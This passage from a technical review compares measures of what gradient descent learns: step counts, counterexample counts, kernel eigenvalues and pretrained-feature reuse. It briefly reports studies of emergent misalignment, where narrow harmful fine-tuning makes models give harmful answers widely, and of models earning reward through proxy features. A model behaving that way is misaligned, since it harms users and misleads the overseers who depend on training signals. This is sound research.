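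They also tested this on images that had a handwritten digit and a single bright pixel, each of which indicated the correct label. On test images where the two conflicted, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit and the one trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. SGD was also better at recognising digits without the pixel, but Muon was better when the pixel was made brighter in training, so neither optimiser avoids shortcuts in general.

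In another experiment, a linear network had to apply the same rule across seven input formats and seven output formats, but training included only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and simplified Muon fit the training data perfectly. Simplified Muon did so faster but generalised poorly to the unseen combinations, which SGD answered correctly.

Batch size and repeated examples can also affect the number of steps. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a result in which SGD's preference for using certain inputs depends on both the step size and the batch size. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work by Charton and Kempe in which, for the same training budget, transformers learned algorithmic tasks faster from a small set of repeated examples than from a larger set seen once. A solution that takes fewer steps may therefore need fewer distinct examples, but neither number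 determines the other.

### When longer training changes the outcome

An early solution is most vulnerable when it gets some training examples wrong. Suppose a shortcut gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 examples, and a network using it gives its predicted label a probability of 95%. With cross-entropy, we can measure the remaining error by adding up the probabilities the network gives to the wrong labels. The total is 95, down from 500 when the network was guessing, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions, which can train a second feature. If the shortcut were always right, the error would shrink towards zero as the network became more confident.

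More data can have a similar effect. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature when the complex feature predicts the labels better by enough to justify its extra complexity.

Another solution can also replace the early one after the early one fits every example, if something keeps changing the weights. Weight decay keeps changing them in grokking. Cross-entropy does the same in the two-feature model that started at (−1, 1), which switched features long after it had fit the training data. Stopping at perfect training accuracy would keep the first solution, while waiting for a very low loss might keep the second. With squared error and no weight decay, the gradient is zero once the fit is exact, so further training doesn't change the weights.

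In reward training, a better behaviour can overtake one that dominates early, but this may take a long time. Suppose a model chooses between a behaviour that earns a reward of 1 and another that earns 2, and the probability $p$ of choosing the second starts at 0.001. The average reward is $1 + p$, so its gradient is the same as before, and the better behaviour again needs about 1,013 units of time to reach a probability of 0.5. After 900 units, it would still appear in only about 1% of outputs, and anyone who stopped training there could easily conclude that the model had settled on the first behaviour.

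## Number of training examples

A program can train for more steps without more data by going through the same examples repeatedly. With one example per update, 128 passes through 400 examples make as many updates as one pass through 51,200 examples, but the sample count is only 400.

"Sample count" can mean the number of examples a model needs to perform well at a task, or the number of counterexamples needed to move it from the proxy to the intended feature. A counterexample is a training example on which the two features disagree and the label follows the intended one. In the film-review experiment, a model can learn to earn full reward without any counterexamples.

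### More passes or more examples

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) varied the number of examples while holding the number of updates fixed. They fine-tuned language models with 4 to 8 billion weights on long written solutions to maths, coding and other problems. After 51,200 updates, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on three maths and science tests when trained once on each of 51,200 examples, and 39% when trained 32 times on each of 1,600 examples.

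Part of this difference arose because models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with 89% for models trained for 32 passes. More passes didn't always help. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes, at 29.1%, and fell to 12.4% with 128. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that extra passes don't reliably improve the task a model is learning and can damage other abilities. In one case, a model's score for following instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

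The number of examples that a model needs therefore depends on how many times it sees each one.

### An ideal learner

Bayes' theorem gives a useful baseline for counterexamples. Suppose a learner compares two complete rules, one based on the proxy and one based on the intended feature, and takes their initial probabilities from description length. The proxy rule is 20 bits shorter, so it starts out $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable. Suppose also that each rule gives a probability of 0.99 to the label it predicts and 0.01 to the other.

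On ordinary examples the rules agree, so the odds don't change. On a counterexample, the proxy rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, which costs it $-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6$ bits, while the intended rule loses only about 0.01 bits. After $k$ counterexamples,

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{proxy})} \approx 6.6k - 20$$

After three counterexamples, the proxy rule is slightly more probable than the intended rule, but a fourth makes the intended rule about 90 times as probable. If 1% of the data are counterexamples, the learner needs 400 examples on average to see four. A random set of 400 has only a 57% chance of containing at least four, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 775 examples.

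Even a large initial advantage takes few counterexamples to overcome. If the proxy rule is 40 bits shorter instead of 20, seven are enough. The number needed depends more on the rules' confidence. If each rule gives a probability of only 0.6 to the label it predicts, a counterexample reduces the advantage by about 0.6 bits, so overcoming a 20-bit advantage takes 35 counterexamples.

The ideal learner can also generalise to a kind of input it has never seen. If every counterexample contains the proxy alone, the rule "positive only if both features hold" still fits the data. But this rule will usually have a longer description than the intended rule, so the learner will favour the intended one.

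### Why gradient descent can behave differently

Gradient descent doesn't compare the probabilities of complete rules, so the proportion of counterexamples can matter more than their number. In the two-feature model with output $3a\theta_a + b\theta_b$, suppose the stronger feature $a$ is the proxy and $b$ is the target. With squared error, one ordinary example and one counterexample are enough to determine the weights, because only $(\theta_a, \theta_b) = (0, 1)$ fits both.

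Reaching those weights can still take many steps. Suppose training starts at (0, 0), averages the loss over the whole dataset at each step and uses a learning rate of 0.1. If one example in 100 is a counterexample, the model follows $a$ at first and begins to follow $b$ after about 160 steps. With one counterexample in 1,000, the switch happens after about 1,630 steps.

A dataset with 100 counterexamples among 10,000 examples has the same average loss as one with a single counterexample among 100, so gradient descent takes the same path on both. The ideal learner would get 100 times as much evidence from the larger dataset. It would learn nothing from seeing an example a second time, whereas gradient descent may need hundreds of passes to make full use of a single counterexample.

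A large network can also memorise the counterexamples, perhaps using irrelevant details such as an unusual name, and keep following the proxy everywhere else. The ideal learner could also combine the proxy rule with a list of exceptions, but specifying which four of 400 examples are exceptions takes about 30 bits, more than the 20 bits that the proxy rule saves. Whether gradient descent memorises the counterexamples depends on how easily the weights can change to fit those details, rather than on how many bits the list takes.

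### Extractability and counterexamples

Lovering and colleagues set out to predict how many counterexamples a pretrained model needs, partly to explain the error about the lawyer and the judge. In that case, the model relied on the proxy even though 10% of the training examples whose sentences shared all their words contradicted it.

In their experiments, the intended feature always gives the correct label. The proxy appears with it in training, except in counterexamples, which contain the proxy alone. They varied the counterexample rate, the share of training examples that are counterexamples, from 0% to 50%. They predicted that a model would need a lower rate if the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy. They measured relative extractability as the proxy's code length divided by the intended feature's, so a higher ratio favours the intended feature.

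The first experiments trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and a counterexample rate of 0.1% was enough to eliminate errors. The paper describes this as "only a handful of examples", although 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples is 200. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large share of the data.

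In the main experiments, four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and a recurrent network with pretrained GloVe word representations classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of about 2,000 sentences, each pairing a grammatical rule with a proxy. For example, the intended feature might be whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the proxy whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" creates a counterexample, because the sentence becomes ungrammatical but still has the proxy.

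For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest counterexample rate at which a model scored above 0.99 on the test set. They calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability across the 20 datasets. A negative correlation means models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In a summary of the work, they also report the correlation between relative extractability and the average test score, which should be positive.

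| Model | Correlation with the counterexample rate needed | Correlation with the average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | 0.14 |

The prediction holds reasonably well on both measures for the four pretrained language models. The GloVe network reached the threshold on only 11 of the 20 datasets, so its results are harder to interpret. For some pairs with a high ratio, models used the intended feature even without counterexamples.

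The thresholds are imprecise. The lowest rates above zero were 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or roughly 2, 20 and 100 sentences, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that needs 3 counterexamples from one that needs 20. T5 generally needed more counterexamples than the other models. Lovering and colleagues think this may be because they trained it with a separate classifier instead of having it write its answers as text.

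The ratio isn't obviously better than a simpler measure, the proxy's code length alone. For RoBERTa, code length had a correlation of −0.73 with the rate needed, almost the same as the ratio's. For T5, code length's correlation was only −0.27, so the ratio helped much more.

Code length depends mostly on how many examples a classifier needs, so these results also connect the two meanings of sample count. The number of examples needed to learn each feature separately helps predict how many counterexamples a model needs when both features are available. To measure the code length of a grammatical feature, Lovering and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the proxy. They used the same kind of proxy-only sentences as counterexamples, which makes the connection less surprising.

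### Counterexamples in reward training

Cruz and colleagues repeated the test with reward in the film-review experiment and others like it. They took a version of GPT-2 with no strong tendency toward positive or negative text and trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update changes the model's output probabilities. A second model scored the sentiment of each continuation, and this score determined the reward.

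Across six pairs of features, models trained without counterexamples earned more reward on conflicting prompts when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. For the three pairs with the easiest intended features, models earned high reward on prompts with the proxy alone at every counterexample rate, including zero. For the other three pairs, models needed counterexamples to do so. The last column below gives the number of counterexamples at each rate for the dataset of 24,576 prompts.

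| Intended feature | Proxy | Relative extractability | Counterexample rate needed | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt says "film", not "movie" | The prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 0.01 | about 250 |
| High rating | The word "review" before the text | 0.57 | 0.05 | about 1,200 |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 | about 12,300 |

The order agrees with the prediction, but there are only three pairs, and the ratios of 0.65 and 0.57 each have a standard deviation of about 0.05 over repeated measurements. The last row is also weaker evidence because, at high counterexample rates, models trained on that pair did much worse on prompts with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. At a rate of 0.5, half of the prompts have the proxy alone and a quarter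 have neither feature, so always writing negative text is right 75% of the time. It would also earn high reward on prompts with the proxy alone, even though the model isn't using the intended feature.

The training data never included prompts with the intended feature alone, and results on these prompts were mixed. For the rating task, more counterexamples led to higher reward on them. For one pair with a very easy intended feature, reward was high even without counterexamples. In most of the other tasks, counterexamples didn't reliably help. Cruz and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in the training data. An ideal learner would usually prefer the shorter rule based on the intended feature, so fine-tuning may depart from the Bayesian example in this way. Cruz and colleagues think the rating task may have been easier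 because both of its features correspond to particular words in fixed positions.

Cruz and colleagues also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they judged that training hadn't reached a good solution. Developers would probably discard such models too. But the results describe only runs that passed this test, and the chance of failing it could depend on the features or the counterexample rate.

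Counting examples is harder in reward training, because the model learns from continuations it writes itself. The runs used 200 batches of 256 prompts, slightly more than two passes through the dataset, and PPO trained on each batch four times. The number of examples therefore depends on whether one counts distinct prompts, continuations or updates.

### How pretraining changes the number needed

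Warstadt and colleagues tested how pretraining affects the number of counterexamples needed to stop a model relying on surface features. In the earlier experiments, most versions of RoBERTa relied on surface features rather than grammatical ones when both predicted the label. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the roughly 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples. Half of the counterexamples had only the grammatical feature and half had only the surface feature, so the rule "positive only if both hold" no longer fit the data. They tested the models on sentences built from different templates, where memorising the counterexamples wouldn't help.

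| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples at which grammar began to win overall |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100, if at all |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already in transition with none |

These are overall patterns, and the results depended heavily on which features were compared. Most models preferred grammatical features to sentence length even without counterexamples, but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. In a task that set irregular past-tense verbs against capitalised titles, the version with the most pretraining needed 10 counterexamples to follow the grammatical feature reliably, while versions pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

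For some models, the number of counterexamples needed may overstate how much simpler the surface rule was. At 6.6 bits per counterexample, a switch between 10 and 30 would imply that the surface rule started with an advantage of about 66 to 200 bits, far more than the 20 bits needed to name one feature out of a million. But training was short, with five passes and batches of 16, so a single counterexample contributed directly to only 5 of about 3,125 updates. Some models may have needed more counterexamples because each one had so little effect on the weights.

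Extractability may not fully explain the effect of pretraining either. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) probed the same RoBERTa models for grammatical and semantic features. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words of pretraining gave 90% of the possible improvement in probe accuracy, and most of the reduction in code length came before 100 million words. Yet the number of counterexamples needed kept falling between 100 million and 30 billion words. The two studies used different features, and even a small change in code length might affect which feature the model prefers. Still, a feature's extractability can nearly level off long before the model comes to prefer that feature.

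### Newer models

The counterexample experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used language models with fewer than a billion weights, all first released in 2018 or 2019. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They added misleading patterns to 10% or 90% of the training data. In one task, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones didn't.

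Raising the proportion from 10% to 90% sometimes reduced accuracy and sometimes had little effect or even improved it. Training on correct answers worked better for questions about documents, while two methods that train on preferences between answers worked better for maths. Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy at only two proportions, so their results don't show how many counterexamples would make a model stop using the misleading pattern. They also didn't test whether extractability predicts that number in larger models.

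Another reason to be careful with these counts is that training examples differ in how much they affect a model. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as incorrect medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. The Bayesian calculation did not include such differences, since it assigned every counterexample the same 6.6 bits.

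A low count can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to erase the models' misalignment almost immediately, but the effect depended on a superficial property of the training data. After the experimenters controlled for that property without changing the examples' meaning, further training could make the models misaligned again.

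## When the measures agree and when they separate

The choice of measure matters mainly when the measures rank candidate solutions differently. In the kernel regime, distance, step count and sample count often give the same ranking because all three depend on the same eigenvalues. Once a network's features change during training, the rankings can differ, and the size of the initial weights can determine whether the network reuses a feature from pretraining.

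### Distance and steps

In the kernel regime with squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of training errors by $I - \eta K$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix. An error $e_0$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ therefore shrinks to

$$e_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\, e_0$$

after $t$ steps. By the minimum-distance formula from earlier, removing it completely moves the weights by a squared distance of $e_0^2/\lambda$. A larger eigenvalue makes an error both faster and shorter to correct.

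In the two-feature model with output $3a\theta_a + b\theta_b$, suppose one training example contains only $a$ and another contains only $b$, so $K$ has eigenvalues of 9 and 1. Both examples start with an error of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Feature | Eigenvalue | Error left after one step | Steps to reach 1% | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 9 | 10% | 2 | 1/9 |
| $b$ | 1 | 90% | 44 | 1 |

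By both measures, $a$ is easier for gradient descent to learn than $b$, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. Learning $b$ takes 22 times as many steps as learning $a$ and moves the weights 3 times as far.

Even this agreement depends on the size of the errors. If the error on $a$ is 5 instead of 1, reducing it to 0.01 takes 3 steps, still far fewer than the 44 for $b$. But the squared distance for $a$ is now 25/9, or about 2.8, which is larger than for $b$, so the two measures disagree. This happens because distance grows in proportion to the error, while the number of steps grows only logarithmically.

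Changing the learning rate can also reverse the order of the step counts without changing the distances. At a learning rate of 0.21, each step overshoots on $a$ and leaves an error 89% as large with the opposite sign, so $a$ takes 40 steps to reach 1% of its initial error, while $b$ takes 20.

### Examples

Sample count depends on eigenvalues too, but these describe the kernel over the whole data distribution, not one training set. Each eigenvalue belongs to an eigenfunction, and any target is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of an eigenfunction as the average share of its coefficient that kernel regression recovers from $n$ examples. They estimate it as

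$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa} = n$$

if there is no explicit penalty. The number $\kappa$ falls as examples are added, and the model learns an eigenfunction well once $\kappa$ is far below its eigenvalue.

Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 9, one of 1 and a thousand of 0.01. Recovering 90% of the first eigenfunction requires $\kappa = 1$, or about 11 examples. Recovering 90% of the second requires $\kappa = 1/9$, or about 84 examples. Ranking the two eigenfunctions by the number of examples they require gives the same order as ranking them by distance or by steps.

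The formula for $\mathcal{L}_i$ is approximate, but Simon and colleagues prove without approximation that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions add up to at most $n$, so the functions share a limited total. Raising one eigenvalue can only help the model learn that eigenfunction and hinder it from learning the others.

Other analyses of kernel regression give the same order. According to *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020), kernels based on dot products learn polynomials of degree $k$ in $d$ dimensions only once the number of examples reaches roughly $d^k/k!$. With 100 dimensions, that is about 100 examples for linear functions, 5,000 for quadratic and 170,000 for cubic. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) uses a similar threshold, but reports that a trained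 network with 4,000 hidden units gave different results from the kernel when there were few examples.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, estimated the eigenvalues for several sets of real photographs using only the covariance of the images, which records how much they vary in each direction. Under their approximation, if one direction has a tenth of the variance of another, a linear function of it has a tenth of the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues, together with a description of the target function, predicted how test error would fall as the dataset grew. They also found that ordinary networks learned polynomials of the images in the predicted order even when the networks' features were changing, so the order can hold outside the kernel regime, at least for these functions.

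### Weight norm and description length

Weight norm agrees with the other measures if training starts with all the weights at zero, since distance from the start then equals weight norm. Otherwise, the smallest squared distance from the start to any fit is $r^TK^{-1}r$, where $K$ is the kernel matrix and $r$ holds the initial errors, while the smallest squared norm of any fit is $y^TK^{-1}y$, where $y$ holds the targets.

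Pretraining can bring the weights close to a solution that uses a weak feature, even if that solution has a larger norm than one that uses a strong feature. Suppose the pretrained weights in the model above are (0, 1) and both targets are 1. The model already fits the example with $b$, so the distance and number of steps needed to use $b$ there are both zero. Using $b$ still adds 1 to the squared norm, while using $a$ adds only 1/9.

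Description length need not follow the eigenvalues. Suppose an input has 20 entries, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of ten of them. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, so specifying the set takes about 18 bits. Describing a weighted sum of all 20 entries takes 160 bits, at 8 bits per weight.

The product is nevertheless much harder to learn for a rotation-invariant kernel, which compares two inputs using only their lengths and their dot product. Very wide fully connected networks have kernels of this kind. Such a kernel gives all 184,756 products the same learnability, and these learnabilities can't add up to more than the number of examples, so with 1,000 examples each is at most 0.0054. The weighted sum combines only 20 functions, and a kernel with large eigenvalues for single entries may need only a small multiple of 20 examples to learn it. Distance and step count are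 also smaller for the weighted sum, because the 184,756 products have equal eigenvalues, whose sum can't exceed the kernel's total.

The prequential code should largely follow the eigenvalues in the kernel regime, because it depends on learning speed.

### Leaving the kernel regime

Diagonal linear networks are among the simplest models that can leave the kernel regime. They multiply each input by its own coefficient and add the results. Each coefficient is a product of trainable numbers, so the output is linear in the inputs but not in the weights.

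*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2020) analyses a network with coefficients $\beta_i = w_{+,i}^2 - w_{-,i}^2$. Every weight starts at $\alpha$, so every coefficient starts at zero. If $\alpha$ is 10, the network can raise a coefficient to 1 by changing its two weights to 10.025 and 9.975. The rate at which the coefficient responds to each weight changes by only 0.25%, so the model is almost linear in its weights. This is the kernel, or lazy, regime. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, one weight has to grow about tenfold to reach the same coefficient, and the coefficient becomes about ten times as responsive to that weight. Training has then changed how easily the network can use the corresponding input, as happens in the rich regime.

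For training with squared error and tiny steps, Woodworth and colleagues prove that the final coefficients minimise

$$\alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}(z/2)$$

among all the coefficients that fit the data exactly. When $\alpha$ is large, this favours a small L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length of the coefficients. When $\alpha$ is very small, it favours a small L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, which tends to leave most coefficients at zero.

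The original two-weight problem shows the transition. Its fits lie on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. The fit with the smallest L2 norm is (0.2, 0.4), and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 0.5). The last column below shows which fit requires the smallest Euclidean change to the stored numbers.

| Starting size $\alpha$ | Fit found by gradient descent | Nearest fit, measured in the stored numbers |
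|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | (0.198, 0.401) |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | (0.026, 0.487) |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | (0.0003, 0.4998) |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the two fits give different outputs on the new input (1, 0), 0.067 and 0.026. Distance is measured here on the same weights that gradient descent adjusts, so a poor choice of weights doesn't explain the mismatch. Woodworth and colleagues show that minimizing distance and running gradient descent lead to the same solutions when $\alpha$ is very large or very small, but approach the L1 limit at different rates. In high dimensions, $\alpha$ may have to be exponentially small before gradient descent closely approximates the L1 solution.

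This changes how many examples the model needs. If only $r$ of $d$ coefficients matter, the solution with the smallest L1 norm can generalise well from a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$, whereas the one with the smallest L2 norm needs a number proportional to $d$. The number of examples needed to learn the same rule from the same data therefore depends on the size of the initial weights. Very small initial weights slow training because they start it near zero, a saddle point where the gradient vanishes, so in this model the setting that needs the fewest examples may take the most steps.

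In deeper versions of the model, the weight norm and the L1 norm can rank solutions differently. If each coefficient is a difference of cubes instead of squares, gradient descent from very small weights still favours a small L1 norm, but explicit weight decay favours a small value of $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/3}$. Suppose the coefficient pairs (0.3, 0.3) and (0.65, 0) both fit the data. The first pair has the smaller L1 norm, 0.6 compared with 0.65, but weight decay favours the second, for which the sum is about 0.75 compared with 0.90.

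Woodworth and colleagues also trained deep ReLU networks and found that standard initial weights put the networks close to the edge of the kernel regime, so ordinary networks may not be near either limit.

### The cost of a pretrained feature

Lippl and Lindsey apply the same analysis to fine-tuning. They pretrain a diagonal linear network from almost zero weights, reset its second-layer (readout) weights to a size $\gamma$, and train it on a new task until the error is zero. They also adjust the first layer so that the network's output starts at zero. If a feature had coefficient $\beta^{\text{pre}}$ after pretraining, giving it coefficient $\beta$ in the new task costs

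$$s\,q\!\left(\frac{2\beta}{s}\right), \qquad s = |\beta^{\text{pre}}| + \gamma^2$$

with the same function $q$ as before. Gradient descent finds the fit with the lowest total cost. A larger $s$ makes a feature cheaper, and a feature gets a large $s$ either from pretraining or from the readout scale, which is the same for every feature.

For a target coefficient of 1, the costs are as follows.

| Readout scale $\gamma$ | Feature with pretrained coefficient 1 | Feature unused in pretraining |
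|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 8.62 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

Only comparisons within a row are predictive, because $\gamma$ is fixed during a run. The unused feature is about nine times as hard for gradient descent as the pretrained one at $\gamma = 0.1$, but only about twice as hard at $\gamma = 1$.

Now suppose that the two features always coincide in fine-tuning and the unused one is three times as large in the input, so it needs a coefficient of only 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the difficulty of fitting the data is 2.15 with the unused feature alone and 0.93 with the pretrained feature alone. The easiest fit is a mixture in which the pretrained feature supplies 85% of the output, so the network follows that feature when the two conflict. At $\gamma = 1$, the difficulty is 0.11 with the unused feature alone and 0.49 with the pretrained one alone. The pretrained feature then supplies only 18% of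 the output, and the network follows the unused feature when the two conflict.

The two cases have the same pretraining, fine-tuning data and pretrained feature strength, and differ only in the size of the readout weights.

### Selecting among pretrained features

In this formula, $s$ also determines whether a network tends to use many pretrained features or only a few. When $s$ is much larger than the coefficient a task needs, the formula's value is close to $\beta^2/s$. Two coefficients of 0.5 then give half the total of a single coefficient of 1, so the network tends to spread its output over all the relevant features. When $s$ is very small, the value is nearly proportional to $|\beta|$ and spreading barely lowers the total, so the network tends to use few features.

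Lippl and Lindsey describe this using two numbers. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the cost rises when the new coefficient grows by 1%. It is 2 for a squared cost and 1 for a proportional one. The feature dependence is the percentage by which the cost changes when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1%, and it lies between −1 and 0. They prove that if $\gamma$ is zero,

$$\text{ℓ-order} + \text{feature dependence} = 1$$

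In the diagonal network, the two numbers sum to 1 because doubling both coefficients exactly doubles the cost. For a new coefficient of 1, they are 1.89 and −0.89 if the pretrained coefficient was also 1, and 1.43 and −0.43 if it was 0.1. A network therefore can't have the strongest preference for both pretrained features and using few features, but it can have some of both.

Lippl and Lindsey call the middle range nested feature selection, in which the network tends to use a small subset of the features it learned in pretraining. This would help if, for example, pretraining had used 40 features and the new task needed only five of them. They produced this behaviour in diagonal networks by shrinking all the weights after pretraining, and the networks then needed fewer examples when the task used fewer of the old features. ReLU networks showed the same benefit without rescaling, although Lippl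 and Lindsey note that they had seen this result before deriving the formula that explains it.

They then tested larger image models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They pretrained each model on 98 classes and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Since they couldn't list the features in these models, they looked for two signs of nested selection in the activations. Fine-tuning should reduce the number of dimensions the activations occupy, and nearly all the remaining dimensions should come from pretraining.

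ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, showed both signs only when its weights were shrunk before fine-tuning, which also improved its accuracy. A Vision Transformer, an image model with an architecture like a language model's, showed both signs without rescaling, and rescaling its weights in either direction lowered its accuracy. The results support a connection between this kind of reuse and good generalisation, but the theory for shallow networks didn't predict which architecture would need rescaling.

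### Relative scale and the four regimes

Anguita and colleagues extend the formula to networks that start pretraining with weights of any size. They also vary the relative scale, which is the size of the first layer's initial weights compared with the second layer's. They identify four regimes of fine-tuning.

| Regime | What the cost favours | Initial weights that lead to it | New tasks that suit it |
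|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | A few features, old or new | Second layer much larger than the first, with the readout then reset near zero | Tasks that need a few new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Spreading the output over strong pretrained features | Very small overall, with a larger first layer | Tasks that use all the old features |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Spreading the output over old and new features alike | Very large overall, or a very large readout for fine-tuning | Tasks in which neither old features nor few features help |
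| Rich, dependent on pretraining | A few features, preferably old ones | Intermediate relative scale, with small weights overall | Tasks that use a subset of the old features |

The two numbers no longer have to add up to 1, but Anguita and colleagues prove that their sum lies between 1 and 2. A measure that depends as strongly as possible on pretraining therefore still can't have the strongest preference for using few features. A sum above 1 is worse for a task that would benefit from both. In the lazy regime that is independent of pretraining, the sum is 2 and the network also has no preference for using few features.

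The relative scale has the most surprising effect, because it doesn't change which function a diagonal network learns in pretraining but does change how the network stores that function, and so what fine-tuning does later. In the earlier problem, the unused feature is three times as large in the input. If the readout is set to zero before fine-tuning, and the network started with equal layers and an overall scale of 0.001, the formula gives the pretrained feature 96% of the output. If the initial weights are instead almost entirely in the second layer (a relative scale of −0.999, where −1 is the minimum), its share is only 3%. Two pretrained networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether fine-tuning mostly reuses the pretrained feature, for the same reason that rescaling the ReLU layers changed the outcome in the section on distance.

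Anguita and colleagues tested these ideas on ResNet-18, again using 98 classes for pretraining and two for fine-tuning, with 50 random choices of the two classes. Giving the earlier layers smaller initial weights than usual improved accuracy after fine-tuning. Larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it, and shrinking the last layer's weights after pretraining helped at intermediate dataset sizes. The effect of the earlier layers' scale also appeared when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, divided the classes differently, or switched to Adam, where it was slightly weaker. The ranking of individual scales wasn't always consistent, and they didn't control how many pretrained features each task could use. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that scale matters than to the detailed map of regimes.

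Their experiment with small transformers controlled the overlap between tasks more directly. They pretrained the models to add and multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 33, 145 or 194. They then fine-tuned the models on arithmetic with nine divisors. Three were the pretraining divisors, three were new but shared prime factors with those, and three had only new prime factors. The second group included 55, which is 5 × 11 and so shares 5 with 145 and 11 with 33.

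Smaller initial weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each number into activations, generally led to lower error after fine-tuning. The three divisors with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. Size alone doesn't explain this, since they average 115, compared with 124 for the three from pretraining. The result fits the idea that the transformers reused features for particular prime factors, but it rests on final errors, which don't show which features they used.

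### What carries over to language models

For diagonal linear networks, the formulas settle part of the argument about concept reuse by showing that pretraining can bias gradient descent toward a feature, even with no penalty on the weights. The bias can be strong enough that gradient descent favors the pretrained feature over a new one that is three times as large in the input. But it can nearly disappear when the initial weights or the readout are large, or when the first layer is small compared with the second.

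The proofs are narrower for ReLU networks, where the smallest weight change is only a heuristic for what gradient descent finds. In tests, some of the predicted effects also occurred in image models and small transformers, but these tests didn't check the cost formula itself.

Applying the formula to a large language model would require a value of $s$ for each concept. In a diagonal network, $s$ is easy to calculate because a feature is one input with one coefficient. But a concept such as honesty may involve many directions in many layers, and several mechanisms may use it in different ways. The theory has no rule for combining these into one pretrained coefficient. It also takes the list of possible features as given, so it can't be used to work out how hard it would be for a language model to build a concept that isn't on the list.

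These models also reset the readout before fine-tuning and start the new task with an output of zero, whereas developers usually keep a language model's output layer and start from its existing behaviour. That behaviour already connects concepts to outputs, and changing those connections may be difficult in ways the formula leaves out. The theorems also assume squared error, tiny steps and training to zero error, while developers typically fine-tune language models with cross-entropy or rewards, use an adaptive optimiser and stop much earlier. If a language model stays in the kernel regime on a particular task, as RoBERTa did on some of the tasks above, the kernel at its pretrained weights is a better guide than the diagonal model. Outside that regime, the diagonal model gives a reason to vary the scale of the weights in experiments on reuse, but it can't predict which concept a language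 model will use.

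## Which measures have predicted what fine-tuning learns

The largest tests of these measures used image networks trained from scratch and examined how well the networks performed on new data. Later studies of fine-tuning looked at what a model forgets or where a harmful behavior spreads. Neither kind of study directly tests whether a measure predicts which of two features a model will use, though the extractability experiments of Lovering and colleagues and of Cruz and colleagues come closer.

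### Thousands of image networks

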